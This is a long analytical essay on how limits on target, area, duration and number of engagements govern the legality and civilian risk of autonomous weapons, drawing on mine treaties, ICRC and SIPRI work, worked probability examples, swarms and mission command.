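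Kayser says the sea and air are simpler environments than land, because they are more uniform and contain fewer objects that a weapon could mistake for its target. When loitering munitions attack targets on land, it is uncertain where and when they will strike, and the civilians and civilian objects there are numerous and varied. According to Kayser, this is why many of these munitions reportedly require an operator to approve each strike.

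Population density isn't enough either. It helps to show how many people an attack on the right target might harm, such as the patients beneath a radar on a hospital roof, but not how many things the weapon might mistake for a target. For example, TASM could have mistaken a merchant ship for a warship on the open sea, where hardly anyone lives.

Boulanin and colleagues suggest judging a weapon's surroundings by how predictable they are, how well its users can observe them, how far the users can control who enters, and how much an enemy can interfere. Armed forces can declare and enforce exclusion zones at sea or in the air, and put up barriers and warnings on land. They already use such measures with sea mines, anti-vehicle mines and air defences. Populated areas are much harder to clear this way. Users must still judge whether an attack inside an exclusion zone is lawful, since a ship's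 crew may not have heard the warning.

In its presentation, CNAS warns that autonomous weapons under the sea or in space could threaten stability between states even if no civilians were nearby. For example, a mistaken attack on a submarine might start a war even if it killed only sailors.

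## Limits on time

People planning an attack can survey a small area thoroughly, but they learn only what was there when they looked. A road that was empty at noon may be full of refugees by two o'clock. A time limit helps because the area has less time to change before the weapon stops attacking.

### Three intervals

Three lengths of time matter when a weapon operates without further human intervention:

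- the delay from activation to the first possible engagement, which for a loitering munition is mostly the flight to its search area
- the active period, in which the weapon may engage targets
- the age of the information, meaning the time since a person last checked the situation while still able to stop the weapon

Suppose the commander in the earlier example launches her radar-hunting munition at 14:00. It reaches its box at 14:10, after a 10-minute delay, and may attack there until her forty-minute limit expires at 14:40, an active period of 30 minutes. A drone last photographed the box at 13:30, so the photographs will be 40 minutes old at the earliest possible strike and 70 minutes old at the latest.

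Halving the active period would cut the larger figure to 55 minutes. Taking new photographs at 13:55 would cut it to 45 without shortening the search. A check after launch could help even more, but only if the commander can still call off the munition. If the drone photographs refugees in the box at 14:25, she needs a working link to do so.

The age of the information matters most for the user's judgement, because she can weigh only the facts she has. Boulanin and colleagues describe the general problem as a growing distance, in time as well as space, between a person's decision to use force and its consequences. In the ICRC's view, an attack with an autonomous weapon begins at activation, so the user must assess in advance every strike that could follow while the weapon is active and allow for any change she could reasonably foresee. She must keep gathering information up to the launch and,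 as far as feasible, during the attack, rather than rely only on instructions issued beforehand.

As a rough illustration of how information becomes outdated, suppose civilian vehicles enter an empty area at random, once every ten hours on average. The chance that at least one has arrived *t* hours after the last check is 1 − e^(−*t*/10). This is about 0.04 per cent after 13 seconds, 11 per cent after 70 minutes and 91 per cent after a day. After a month, an arrival is practically certain.

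Real traffic is less random than this. A commander may know that farmers drive to market on Thursdays, but she may not foresee that a whole village will flee at once. Some facts also last much longer than others. A hospital usually stays in place for years, an army may return a requisitioned truck within a week, and a soldier can surrender in seconds. A time limit strict enough for one kind of target may therefore be far too loose for another.

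Anderson, Reisner and Waxman (2014) argue in *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems* that attacking a target sooner after identifying it leaves less time for the target to move or for civilians to come near. They cite the 2011 war in Libya, where NATO's crewed aircraft were reportedly too slow and could not stay overhead long enough to hit mobile vehicles accurately in towns. NATO asked the United States for surveillance drones and then for armed ones.

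The Libyan case is a good argument for endurance when somebody is watching, since a drone that stays overhead for hours can keep its operators' information up to date. It is a weaker argument for autonomy, because a munition that dives within seconds of detecting a radar has current data on the radar but none on the patients beneath it.

### From seconds to months

Interceptors such as Phalanx and active protection systems have the shortest engagements, dealing with a threat in seconds or less, but their active period can last for hours if crews leave them switched on. The information usually stays recent because the crew is nearby, can follow events and can switch the system off. If the crew left a Phalanx running and went ashore, each engagement would still take seconds, but nobody would be checking what had sailed into range.

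Loitering munitions can search for hours, the Harpy for about two and a half. Their fuel limits how long they can search, even if the timer fails and the operator loses contact.

Large uncrewed submarines can stay at sea for weeks or months, but endurance alone does not make them autonomous weapons, and many carry only sensors. Others can deliver weapons. Boeing built one of these, the Orca, for the US Navy with minelaying as a main intended task. If people choose where such a vehicle lays its mines, the length of its voyage matters less than the life of the mines, which may still threaten ships after the vehicle has returned.

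An uncrewed submarine armed with torpedoes would be harder to supervise than an aircraft, because most radio signals barely penetrate seawater. It might have to come near the surface or release a buoy for a person to approve each attack, and either could reveal its position. A navy might therefore prefer to let it attack without approval, which could mean an attack weeks after the last human check.

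CAPTOR, the moored mine that releases a torpedo, can wait for months before it attacks. The torpedo runs for only minutes, but the people who laid the mine may have last considered that patch of sea months before. CAPTOR needs electrical power to detect a submarine, so its battery limits how long it can work, but many simpler mines have no such physical limit.

### Weapons with no natural end

A basic landmine has a crude target profile and stays in one place. Its spatial limit is very tight, since a small anti-personnel mine threatens only people within a few metres. But a pressure plate needs no fuel or battery, so the mine stays active until somebody clears it, something sets it off or its parts decay.

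Suppose an army mines a track in May, when only enemy soldiers use it. By September the front has moved 50 km and farmers are driving on the track again. The mines still respond to the same weight, but the facts behind the decision to lay them have changed. Sauer (2024) points out in *An Ethical Mine Field?* that anti-personnel mines often harm civilians many years after the fighting has ended. The ICRC contrasts mines with other autonomous weapons, which armed forces mostly supervise and keep away from civilians.

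Armies value mines partly because they last. Sauer describes how Russian anti-tank mines helped to stop Ukraine's counter-offensive in 2023, after which Finland, Poland and the Baltic states began planning defensive lines of their own. If the mines in such a line expired after a month, the army would have to keep replacing them, perhaps for years and perhaps under fire. A time limit therefore makes mines significantly less useful to an army, but it makes little difference to an interceptor, whose crew can switch it on again each morning.

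### What the treaties require

States set time limits for naval mines in Hague Convention VIII of 1907. In the preamble, they acknowledged that they could not at the time ban automatic contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them. According to the text published by the U.S. Department of State, the convention forbids laying unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them.

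The hour starts when control ends, so the rule limits how old the information can get more than how long the mine is active. A crew could keep a drifting mine under control all day, and the mine could then stay active for one more hour. A mine also drifts farther the longer it is left. In a current of 2 km/h, it would travel 2 km in the permitted hour and 48 km in a day.

The rule for anchored mines is much looser. They must become harmless as soon as they break free of their moorings. While the mines remain moored, states need only "do their utmost" to make them harmless within a limited time, and the convention does not specify how long. If states stop watching the mines, they must announce the danger zones as soon as military needs permit. After the war, states must do their utmost to remove the mines.

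The convention also has a large gap, because it applies only if every state fighting in the war is a party. A single non-party could therefore release all the others from it, although customary law might still bind them. *International Law on Naval Mines* (Plotnikov, 2025) could not establish with certainty whether Ukraine had accepted the convention's obligations, but found strong grounds to believe that Ukraine complies in practice. *The Naval Minefield of Customary International Humanitarian Law* describes the convention as the only treaty law on non-nuclear naval mines, weapons that more than fifty countries hold.

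These rules fit CAPTOR badly because it releases its torpedo without a ship touching it, and lawyers disagree over whether the convention covers such mines. The convention does require torpedoes to become harmless if they miss, so it seems to apply more clearly to the few minutes after CAPTOR releases its torpedo than to the months it waits beforehand.

For land mines, the most precise limits are in *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), usually called Amended Protocol II. This protocol to the CCW entered into force in December 1998 and has 106 parties, according to the United Nations' *Protocol II, as amended on 3 May 1996*, a record of its status. It does not apply to anti-ship mines. Its technical annex sets two standards for anti-personnel mines that aircraft, artillery or rockets scatter from a distance:

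- No more than 10 per cent of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days.
- With a back-up that deactivates them, no more than one in 1,000 may still work as mines after 120 days.

If an army scattered 10,000 such mines, the standards would allow up to 1,000 to remain after 30 days and up to 10 to remain dangerous after 120 days. If the self-destruction mechanism only just met its standard, the back-up could fail in no more than one in a hundred of the remaining mines. These are requirements for design and construction, so they do not guarantee that mines lying in mud or snow will perform as well.

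The table sets these standards beside the protocol's rules for other land mines.

| Type of mine | How an army lays it | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel | Scattered from a distance | The 30-day and 120-day standards |
| Anti-personnel | By other means, outside a marked area | The same standards |
| Anti-personnel | By other means, inside a marked area | No fixed period, but soldiers must monitor the area, keep civilians out and clear the mines before leaving |
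| Anti-vehicle | Scattered from a distance | No fixed period; a self-destruction or self-neutralization mechanism "to the extent feasible", and a back-up |
| Anti-vehicle | By other means | No fixed period and no required mechanism |

For all of them, the protocol requires clearance or continued protective measures without delay after active hostilities end.

The rule for marked areas relies on people to keep checking, rather than on a timer. It can fail if the enemy captures the area, since the protocol then releases the army that laid the mines from its duties to guard and clear them. The enemy must take over the protection as far as it can, but may not know exactly where the mines are. The protocol also allows up to 72 hours without a marked and fenced perimeter for certain mines that throw fragments in one direction, if the mines are right beside the unit that placed them and the soldiers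 keep civilians away.

States could postpone meeting the self-destruction and deactivation standards for up to nine years, until December 2007, for mines made before the protocol entered into force in December 1998. Many states have gone further than the protocol and prohibited anti-personnel mines altogether, 164 of them by October 2024, according to Sauer.

### How a weapon stops, and how that can fail

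Self-destruction usually relies on a timer that sets off the weapon's own explosive. If the timer or the fuse fails, a live munition remains. Even when the mechanism works, the explosion may injure someone nearby. Self-neutralization uses a mechanism that disables the weapon without an explosion, but this mechanism can also fail.

A self-deactivating weapon stops working when an essential component, such as a battery, irreversibly runs out. Nothing has to trigger this, so it is a good back-up, but it is no use in a mine that needs no power. The explosive also stays in the ground, and a farmer or clearance team may be unable to tell a deactivated mine from a live one. *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* bans self-deactivating mines with an anti-handling device that can still go off when somebody tries to remove the mine after it has deactivated.

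A person can also stop a weapon remotely by recalling it or switching it off. Unlike a timer, a person can respond to new events, but only if the link works and they know that something is wrong. The German anti-tank mine PARM has no such link. It stands beside a road, fires at a vehicle that presses hard enough on a fibre-optic cable, and deactivates automatically after a set period. Sauer warns that a heavy civilian truck with a pebble stuck in its tyre might trigger it. Even if the army learned that heavy civilian trucks were coming, it could not switch the mine off remotely.

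Sauer imagines a successor that soldiers could switch off by radio and asks whether it should shut itself down if it loses the link. Shutting down would let an enemy open a path through the minefield by jamming the signal, but staying active would leave a live mine that its owners could no longer stop. As one compromise, the mine could wait an hour for the signal to return before shutting down, much like the drifting mines of 1907, but an enemy who could jam the signal for longer would still get through.

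The authority to attack can also expire, and the weapon may keep operating when it does. Suppose the commander had written her 40-minute limit in an order but had not entered it into the munition. After 40 minutes, nobody would have authority to continue the attack, but the munition would keep searching until its three-hour timer ended the mission. If she had lost the link to the munition, it could attack without authority for another 2 hours and 20 minutes. Entering the limit as a mission parameter would prevent this, provided the munition's clock worked.

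None of these mechanisms determines whether an attack is lawful. The ICRC says a self-deactivation feature does not by itself satisfy the duty to take all feasible precautions. If a commander could feasibly use another weapon that would let her intervene before the strike, and so cause less harm to civilians, the law may require her to use it. The ICRC wants any autonomous weapon that its user cannot deactivate to have a self-destruction or self-neutralization mechanism, with a self-deactivation feature as a back-up. This wording closely follows the protocol's rule for scattered anti-vehicle mines, but omits "to the extent feasible".

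### Are mines autonomous weapons?

The ICRC calls victim-triggered mines and booby traps "rudimentary autonomous weapons" because they detect a person or object and explode without human intervention. *What are LAWS?*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), similarly lists anti-vehicle and anti-personnel mines among weapons with autonomous functions.

Others require the weapon to do more than be triggered. Anderson and colleagues accept that mines might fit the definition if "select" means merely "triggered", but they concentrate on weapons designed to choose among targets. Sauer argues that a tripwire mine is either on or off and selects nothing, whereas an anti-tank mine that uses a sensor to pick its targets is autonomous in a crude way.

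If selecting a target only means responding to some things and ignoring others, even a pressure-plate mine does it, because it explodes under a boot but not under a mouse. Requiring the weapon to compare several possible targets would exclude mines, but it might also exclude a munition that dives on the first radar it detects. Sauer's position seems to fit ordinary usage best, but it depends on how much sorting counts as selection, and designers can add sorting gradually.

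If mines count as autonomous weapons, then autonomous weapons without a practical time limit have existed for more than a century. Brief operation would then not be an essential feature of such weapons, and any claim that today's autonomous weapons work only for short periods would need an exception for mines.

Even if mines don't count as autonomous weapons, they show what can happen when a weapon strikes long after a person last checked its surroundings. The ICRC uses them in *Autonomous weapons* (2021), a statement to the GGE, to answer the objection that there is too little evidence of harm to justify new rules. It says that the dangers of victim-activated weapons are well documented, and that the mine treaties left the underlying problem largely unaddressed in other weapons.

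The comparison is limited because much of the harm from mines comes from their crude target profiles. Sauer's imagined mine would fire only at something that weighed, looked and sounded like a Russian T-72 tank and gave off similar heat. It would probably not fire at the farmers in September. But Ukraine also uses T-72s, and these readings would not show whether the crew was Russian or Ukrainian, or whether the two sides had signed a ceasefire that morning. Better sensors can make some old information less important, but they do not replace a person who checks the facts that sensors cannot detect.

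States did not accept strict time limits for every mine either. *Anti-vehicle mines, victim-activation and automated weapons*, by the British campaign group Article 36, reports that several CCW delegations opposed proposals to limit the active life of anti-vehicle mines in certain uses. Anti-vehicle mines are less likely than anti-personnel mines to kill people on foot, and armies still rely on them to stop tanks. Governments that want other long-lasting weapons for similar reasons may also oppose limiting them to a fixed number of days.

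## How the limits work together

The effect of each limit depends on the other two. A long active period matters little if nobody enters the area, and a crude target profile matters little if the weapon is active for ten seconds. But a weapon with one very strict limit can still be dangerous if the others are loose.

### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented figures, a munition searches for military trucks and mistakes 1 per cent of similar-looking civilian vehicles for targets. There are 0.5 of these lookalikes per square kilometre, so the munition encounters 10 in a search area of 20 square kilometres. The chance that it rejects all 10 is 0.99 to the power of 10, or 90.4 per cent, which leaves a 9.6 per cent chance of at least one false match. With an error rate *p* and *n* lookalikes, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

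The first row of the table describes a search so short that no new vehicles arrive. Each later row loosens one limit. In the rows for longer searches, two new lookalikes enter the area every hour.

| What changes | Lookalikes met | Error rate | Chance of at least one false match | Average number of false matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 1% | 9.6% | 0.1 |
| The area grows to 2,000 km² | 1,000 | 1% | Over 99.9% | 10 |
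| The search lasts an hour | 12 | 1% | 11.4% | 0.12 |
| The search lasts a day | 58 | 1% | 44% | 0.58 |
| The search lasts 30 days | 1,450 | 1% | Over 99.9% | 14.5 |
| A wider target profile raises the error rate | 10 | 5% | 40% | 0.5 |

A commander could therefore confine the munition to 20 square kilometres and still be almost certain of a false match if she left it there for a month. A short search over a large enough area would have the same result. Even a short search of a small area would carry a 40 per cent chance of a false match if the target profile were carelessly written.

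When several limits loosen together, their effects multiply. An area of 2,000 square kilometres has a boundary ten times as long as that of a 20-square-kilometre area of the same shape, so perhaps 20 lookalikes would cross it every hour instead of two. Over 30 days the munition would encounter 15,400 lookalikes, and with a 5 per cent error rate it would wrongly accept about 770 of them. Made separately, the three changes would add only about 25 false matches in total.

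One strict limit can also make up for a loose one. To search 2,000 square kilometres at roughly the original risk, the munition would need an error rate of 0.01 per cent, a hundred times lower than before. Keeping all civilian vehicles out of the area would also work, whatever the error rate.

### What the example leaves out

The formula treats the errors as independent, meaning that an error on one vehicle does not change the chance of an error on another. Real errors tend to come in groups. If all 10 lookalikes were the same model, covered in the same dust, the software might accept either all of them or none. The chance of at least one error would then be 1 per cent rather than 9.6 per cent, but an error would put all 10 vehicles at risk. The average number of false matches would still be 0.1, so the average is less sensitive to the assumption of independence than the chance of at least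 one error is.

The munition also looks at each vehicle only once. If it circled and looked five times, with an independent 1 per cent chance of error each time, the risk would rise from 9.6 to nearly 40 per cent. The example further assumes that the munition finds every lookalike, that none leaves before it does, and that every false match leads to a strike.

Even when a weapon correctly identifies a truck as its target, the strike can kill people standing beside it. A weapon can also cause harm on its way to the target. A speaker at an expert meeting recorded in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) described a ground robot with strict limits on its target but complete freedom to choose its route. The robot could do damage simply by driving through a village.

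### Capping the number of engagements

A commander or designer can also limit how many times a weapon may attack. Many loitering munitions can attack only once because they destroy themselves when they strike.

In the 2,000 square kilometre search, the munition makes 10 false matches on average. With a cap of one engagement, it can hit at most one civilian vehicle. But if the area contains no military trucks, the chance that it hits a civilian vehicle is still over 99.9 per cent, because the cap takes effect only after the first strike.

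The cap does lower the chance of error somewhat if there are real targets to use it up. With 10 military trucks in the area, all of which the munition recognizes, its first match would still be a civilian vehicle about half the time, which is a very high error rate for a weapon with the strictest possible cap. A cap also limits engagements rather than casualties, and a single strike on a full bus could kill more people than several strikes on empty trucks.

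The ICRC wants states to limit the number of engagements, and cites the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions as a precedent. Cluster munitions scatter smaller explosive submunitions over an area. The convention exempts weapons that have fewer than ten submunitions and meet several other conditions. For example, each submunition must be able to detect and engage a single target object, and must have electronic mechanisms for self-destruction and self-deactivation. States therefore combined the cap on submunitions with requirements on targeting and on how long the submunitions remain dangerous.

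### What counts as one attack

IHL's rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to an attack, and the people who plan or decide on the attack have to judge whether it complies. IHL does not express acceptable risk as a percentage.

To make that judgement, a commander needs to foresee reasonably well what the weapon might hit, where and when. Timing affects both the military advantage and the danger to civilians. Destroying a radar may bring a large advantage an hour before an air raid and very little an hour after it, even if nothing near the radar has changed.

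According to the ICRC, activating a weapon against military vehicles is an indiscriminate attack if the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger strikes. A commander who sent the truck-hunting munition over 2,000 square kilometres would clearly fail this test. The 20 square kilometre search is a harder case. Boulanin and colleagues say a user must have "reasonable certainty" about a weapon's effects, but lawyers could disagree about whether a 9.6 per cent chance of a false match is low enough to meet that standard.

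They also disagree about when an attack begins. On one view, it begins when the weapon detects or selects a target. Boulanin and colleagues agree with the ICRC that it begins at activation, because from then on the weapon endangers anyone in the area who fits its target profile, even if its sensors have not yet detected them. They cite a 1982 survey of military lawyers, who generally felt that an attack occurs whenever a mine directly endangers a person. The starting point matters because, if the attack began only at detection, there might be nobody in a position to judge it then.

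The Protocol I definition of an attack, "acts of violence against the adversary", also leaves open how much violence a single attack can contain. Richard Moyes, of the campaign group Article 36, told the ICRC meeting in 2016 that a mission can become too long or too wide to count as one attack. His argument runs as follows:

1. The law requires a human legal judgement for each attack.
2. An attack can include several uses of force against several objects, but it must have some boundary in space, time or purpose. Otherwise a general could approve a whole campaign because its overall effects seemed acceptable, even if some of the strikes within it were unlawful.
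3. A machine therefore may not move from one attack to the next, or choose a new military objective, without another human judgement.
4. If armed forces call ever larger autonomous missions "an attack", they will make that judgement less often and with less knowledge of the facts.

Moyes gave the example of a group of fighting vehicles. If a commander knows the group is within a small area, she might reasonably treat a strike on all of them as one attack. As the area grows, she knows less about what else is in it. At some point she knows too little to make a legal judgement, but Moyes accepted that existing law doesn't define that point.

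Defenders of larger missions can reply that IHL sets no maximum area, duration or number of targets for an attack. They can also point to the ten states, including Australia, France, Germany and the United Kingdom, that want an attack's military advantage assessed as a whole rather than strike by strike. Suppose a commander launches 12 munitions at 12 radars to open a corridor for her aircraft. Destroying one radar would achieve little if the other 11 kept working, so it would be strange to value each strike on its own.

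This reply counters the claim that an attack must fit within a fixed number of hours or square kilometres, but it does little to justify a month-long hunt for any truck in a province. The 12 strikes belong together because they all serve to open the corridor, whereas the strikes in the long hunt may have little in common except the weapon. The ICRC accepts that a user may consider the wider attack when strikes are related in this way, but says that even an attack considered as a whole must be "a finite event with defined limits".

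The ICRC largely avoids the question of size by treating each engagement as a separate attack that begins at activation. On this view, the month-long hunt is an unknown number of attacks, all launched at once by a commander who has to vouch for each of them. It is a little odd to say that a commander has launched attacks before anyone can tell how many there will be, if any. But this view does prevent armed forces from avoiding a judgement by calling a long series of strikes one attack. It also explains why area and duration matter legally even though the law sets no maximum for either, since each additional square kilometre or hour adds possible strikes that the commander has to foresee.

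### Three kinds of control

The most detailed account of how to combine limits comes from a 2020 project by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC. Boulanin and colleagues, who wrote its report, divide the available measures into three kinds. In the truck example, each kind would change different numbers:

- **Controls on the weapon's parameters of use** restrict its targets, area, duration and effects. They lower the error rate or the number of lookalikes it meets.
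- **Controls on the environment**, such as barriers, warnings and exclusion zones, reduce the density of lookalikes and the rate at which new ones arrive.
- **Controls through human–machine interaction** allow people to supervise the weapon and intervene. They reduce the share of false matches that become strikes.

The project held a workshop in June 2019 where experts disagreed about how far technology could replace these controls. Some thought a sufficiently sophisticated weapon would need less control by its user during an attack. Others thought IHL requires people to make the key judgements however good the weapon is. But both groups agreed that users would need, at a minimum, all three kinds of control.

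The participants also worked through fictional missions on land, at sea and in the air, and found that probably no single combination would suit every mission. A weapon that operates for a long time needs a narrower target profile and a tighter area. An interceptor that reacts faster than a person can follow needs stricter parameters and a more controlled environment, because supervision adds less. If an enemy is likely to jam the link to a weapon, its users need to rely more on limits that work without the link. Boulanin and colleagues say that all foreseeable uses would need a combination of the three kinds of limit, although they accept that a weapon used only against objects might not need live supervision in some narrow circumstances.

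C-RAM, which defends military bases against rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds, combines limits of this kind. According to a speaker at the ICRC meeting in 2016, its computer receives constant updates on the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft and works out zones in which the system may fire. Rounds that miss destroy themselves to reduce the danger to people below. The commander switches the system on for limited periods, watches it and can switch it off. The speaker said there had been no reports of collateral damage in 11 years. This is encouraging, but it covers only reported damage and doesn't show which precautions mattered most.

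Supervision reduces the risk of a wrongful strike but does not replace the other controls. Suppose a supervisor stops nine out of every ten false matches by the truck-hunting munition. The chance of a wrongful strike falls to 1 per cent over 20 square kilometres, but it is still 63 per cent over 2,000. Stopping nine out of ten is also optimistic. Boulanin and colleagues report that people tend to monitor a system less closely the more reliable it seems, and that they struggle to take over suddenly in an emergency. After the Patriot shootdowns in 2003, a commander asked how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". On a longer mission, the munition therefore encounters more lookalikes while its supervisor becomes less attentive.

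### Matching control to the mission

If the right combination of limits depends on the mission, rules could require different degrees of human control for each mission. Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini propose that the required degree of control depend on what a weapon attacks, where and for how long.

A classification that Boulanin and colleagues adapt from Amoroso and others shows what the degrees might be:

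1. People consider each target before starting any use of force.
2. The system lists possible targets and people choose from the list.
3. The system selects a target and people must approve the strike.
4. The system selects and attacks, but people can veto or cancel the strike.

In a hypothetical example, a state might accept the fourth degree for a ship's gun that fires at missiles for a few minutes on the open sea. It might require the third for a munition that hunts tanks in a desert for an hour, and the first for any strike near a town. If the tank hunt lasted a day or moved to farmland, the state could require the second degree without banning the munition.

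Unlike a separate ceiling for each limit, this approach takes account of how the limits combine, but it is harder to write down. Three classes of target, four kinds of place and three lengths of mission already make 36 combinations, and states would have to agree on each one or on a rule for working them out. The degrees can also mislead. Boulanin and colleagues warn that the second and third degrees may amount to autonomous weapons in disguise if people rubber-stamp the system's suggestions.

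At the ICRC meeting in 2016, Kerstin Vignard of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research suggested a way for states to find out where more control becomes necessary. They could start with highly automatic systems that they already accept, "dial up" autonomy in parameters such as mobility and operating time, and record the point at which each legal, technical, operational or ethical concern arises.

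States could try this with the Phalanx gun by imagining it on a truck instead of a ship, then switched on for a month, and then allowed to fire at vehicles as well as missiles. If they started from the original gun each time, they could easily tell which change caused which concern.

But changing one limit at a time would not show how the limits multiply each other's effects. In the truck example, it would reveal about 25 extra false matches and miss more than 700. Vignard did not say that states should change only one parameter at a time, and she warned in the same talk that features that cause no trouble today could raise new concerns when combined. Testing every combination would take much longer. With five parameters and four settings each, changing one at a time gives 15 cases besides the starting point, while trying every combination gives 1,023. A sensible compromise might be to begin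 with single changes and then combine those that came closest to causing concern.

### Swarms

A swarm is a group of weapons that exchange information and coordinate their actions. Each weapon can have strict limits even if the swarm as a whole has hardly any.

A group could contain 100 of the truck-hunting munitions, each limited to its own 20 square kilometres, a short search and one engagement. If there are no military trucks in the search areas, each munition has a 9.6 per cent chance of hitting a civilian vehicle. Together they search 2,000 square kilometres, can carry out 100 engagements and will hit between nine and ten civilian vehicles on average. If new munitions replaced those that ran out of fuel, the group could keep hunting for a month even though no munition flew for more than an hour.

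A commander who launched 100 unconnected munitions would face the same risk, so this part of the problem comes from the number of munitions rather than their coordination. Coordination, however, can spread errors. If one munition misidentifies a bus as a military truck and transmits its location, several others may attack the same bus. If each munition flies towards the latest reported find, a single false match near a village could draw dozens of them there, even though no designer programmed them to gather near villages.

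The ICRC warns that complex swarms may show such emergent behaviour, and that users could predict their performance only in terms of probabilities. It doubts that a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects, and concludes that swarms of this kind based on machine learning would probably be indiscriminate by nature. The reliance on probabilities seems a weak reason for this conclusion, because a single munition's error rate is also a probability and commanders already accept some uncertainty about the effects of ordinary weapons. The objection is much stronger if nobody can estimate the probabilities. Tests of one munition may be a poor guide to how a hundred will behave together, and testers cannot easily reproduce a battle with a hundred munitions and an enemy trying to confuse them.

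The ICRC points out that swarms used against people could also strike soldiers again after they had been wounded or had tried to surrender. IHL forbids conducting hostilities on the basis that there will be no survivors. Limiting each weapon to one engagement would not prevent these repeat strikes, because the next weapon to arrive would still have its one engagement left.

Supervision is also hard to scale up. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by the researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, in which the number of people needed to operate robots safely is the number of vehicles plus the number of payloads plus one. One munition with one warhead would need three people, and 100 such munitions would need 201. An army with that many people to spare would have less reason to want a swarm, so in practice a few supervisors would probably watch many weapons and have little time for each.

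Designers could instead set limits for the group as a whole, with one boundary, one end time and one total number of engagements. The boundary and the end time are fairly simple, because each munition can check its own position and clock. To keep to the total, however, each munition needs to know how many times the others have attacked. Suppose the total is five, and the enemy jams the links after the third engagement. The designers then have much the same choice as with Sauer's imagined mine, between letting jamming disable the weapons and letting the limit fail. Before launch, the commander could avoid this choice by permitting only five munitions to attack and using the other 95 to search. Jamming would not affect that cap, but the five might be far from the trucks the others found.

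## What a weapon without such limits would be

Every weapon has some limits. Even a swarm that hunted for a month on fresh munitions would stop when the supply ran out. A weapon "without limits" therefore has to mean one that lacks the limits people impose, chiefly the mission parameters: its targets, area, duration and number of engagements. There are three ways this could happen:

- **Unset parameters.** People activate the weapon without setting the parameters. They rarely leave out all four, so it helps to ask about each one.
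- **Overwide parameters.** People set the parameters, but so widely that they cannot foresee the attacks well enough to judge them.
- **Self-set parameters.** The weapon can set or change the parameters itself, so a limit that was tight at launch may not stay tight.

Whether parameters are overwide depends partly on what the user knows. A commander who orders an attack on any radar in a province over the next month has set a class of target, an area and a duration, but she can't know what will be beside those radars in three weeks. Even an area 10 km by 10 km might be overwide if she had no recent photographs of it. The other two senses of lacking limits depend less on her knowledge. An inspector could read the orders to see whether a parameter is missing, and examine the software to see whether the weapon can change one.

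### Four cases

The table applies the three senses to three machines and a group of soldiers.

| Case | Unset? | Overwide? | Self-set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An old minefield with no self-destruction | Yes, the duration | Not at first | No |
| An underwater vehicle ordered to sink enemy warships until recalled | Yes, the area | Yes | No |
| A drone force that rearms itself and chooses objectives from a general aim | Yes, nearly everything | Yes | Yes |
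| A human patrol with the same general aim | Yes, nearly everything | Yes | Yes |

The army that laid the minefield chose the place, and each mine can explode only once, so the limits on area and task are tight. But the army set no duration, which shows that a weapon can lack a limit without being intelligent. The mines will eventually decay, but that is a physical limit rather than a mission parameter, because nobody chose when it would happen. The parameters became too wide only as the army's knowledge of who used the ground went out of date.

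The order to the underwater vehicle specifies a class of target, and the number of torpedoes on board limits how many engagements are possible. The order does not limit the area, however. At 5 knots, the vehicle could travel more than 13,000 km in 60 days, enough to sail from Southampton to New York and back.

An order to attack "until recalled" limits the attack's duration only if the recall arrives. If the vehicle comes up to listen for messages once a day, it could go on attacking for nearly a day after a ceasefire. If its antenna breaks, the order never expires. The navy could instead make permission to attack lapse after a week unless a new message renews it, but jamming could then end the mission, as with Sauer's imagined mine.

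Even with a perfect link, the vehicle's parameters would be too wide, because the navy can't foresee whether it will find a warship alone in mid-ocean, alongside a ferry, or flying a white flag. But the vehicle doesn't set its own parameters, since it can't rewrite its orders or its list of targets.

Suppose a commander tells the drone force to keep supplies from reaching enemy troops in a province, without specifying what to attack. The force might begin with fuel depots, move on to bridges, and then select a port 200 km outside the province as the best place to stop the supplies. It also rearms itself, so it isn't physically limited to one attack, as most loitering munitions are.

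A machine can make some choices without changing its parameters, however. When the newer Harpy switches to secondary targets, for example, it follows a rule that people set before launch. If the commander restricted the drone force to military vehicles in one district until Friday, and the force couldn't override her, it would be planning within her parameters, no matter how clever its plans were.

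A very simple program, with no machine learning, can widen its own limits. A munition could, for example, start with a 10 km by 10 km box and move each edge outwards by 5 km for every hour in which it finds nothing. After six hours the box would measure 70 km by 70 km, 49 times its original area. If nothing stopped the growth, nobody would have set the area. If the designers stopped it at 20 km by 20 km, people would still have fixed the outer limit, and the commander could judge the attack by that larger box.

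### What the human patrol shows

Armies often give people orders as general as the drone force's. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) describes mission command, which goes back to the Prussian army and which NATO has adopted as its overarching philosophy of command. A commander states the purpose, the outcome she wants and how much risk she will accept, and trusts her subordinates to decide how to achieve it. A patrol ordered to stop supplies might spend weeks out of contact, choosing which roads to watch and which convoys to ambush.

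On paper, the patrol lacks limits in all three senses, and few people would call the order reckless for that reason. The commander can't predict each strike by the patrol or by the drone force, so that unpredictability is not a sufficient objection to the drone force.

The comparison doesn't show that she may give the machines the same order, because soldiers have their own legal duties under IHL and machines don't. When a truck comes down the road, the soldiers on the spot have to judge whether it is a military objective and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. With the drone force, the commander is the last person to make that judgement, and she makes it before anyone knows which trucks will come. The law allows her to send the patrol without knowing this because the soldiers will judge each truck when it arrives.

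The patrol's order also has more limits than it appears to. Hepworth and colleagues list setting rules and constraints, and monitoring progress, among the functions of mission command. Soldiers also understand much that isn't written down. They know, for example, that an order to stop supplies doesn't mean they should poison the province's wells.

If a future machine could make these judgements as well as a soldier does, civilians might be no worse off, and perhaps better off, given the mistakes that soldiers make. This seems a serious argument about outcomes, but it would still be unclear who was responsible for a wrongful strike. Such machines could also operate on a larger scale than soldiers. A patrol of ten people has to sleep, and if its leader misreads an order, only those ten act on the mistake. A software error could make a thousand drones all carry out an order wrongly in the same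 way on the same night.

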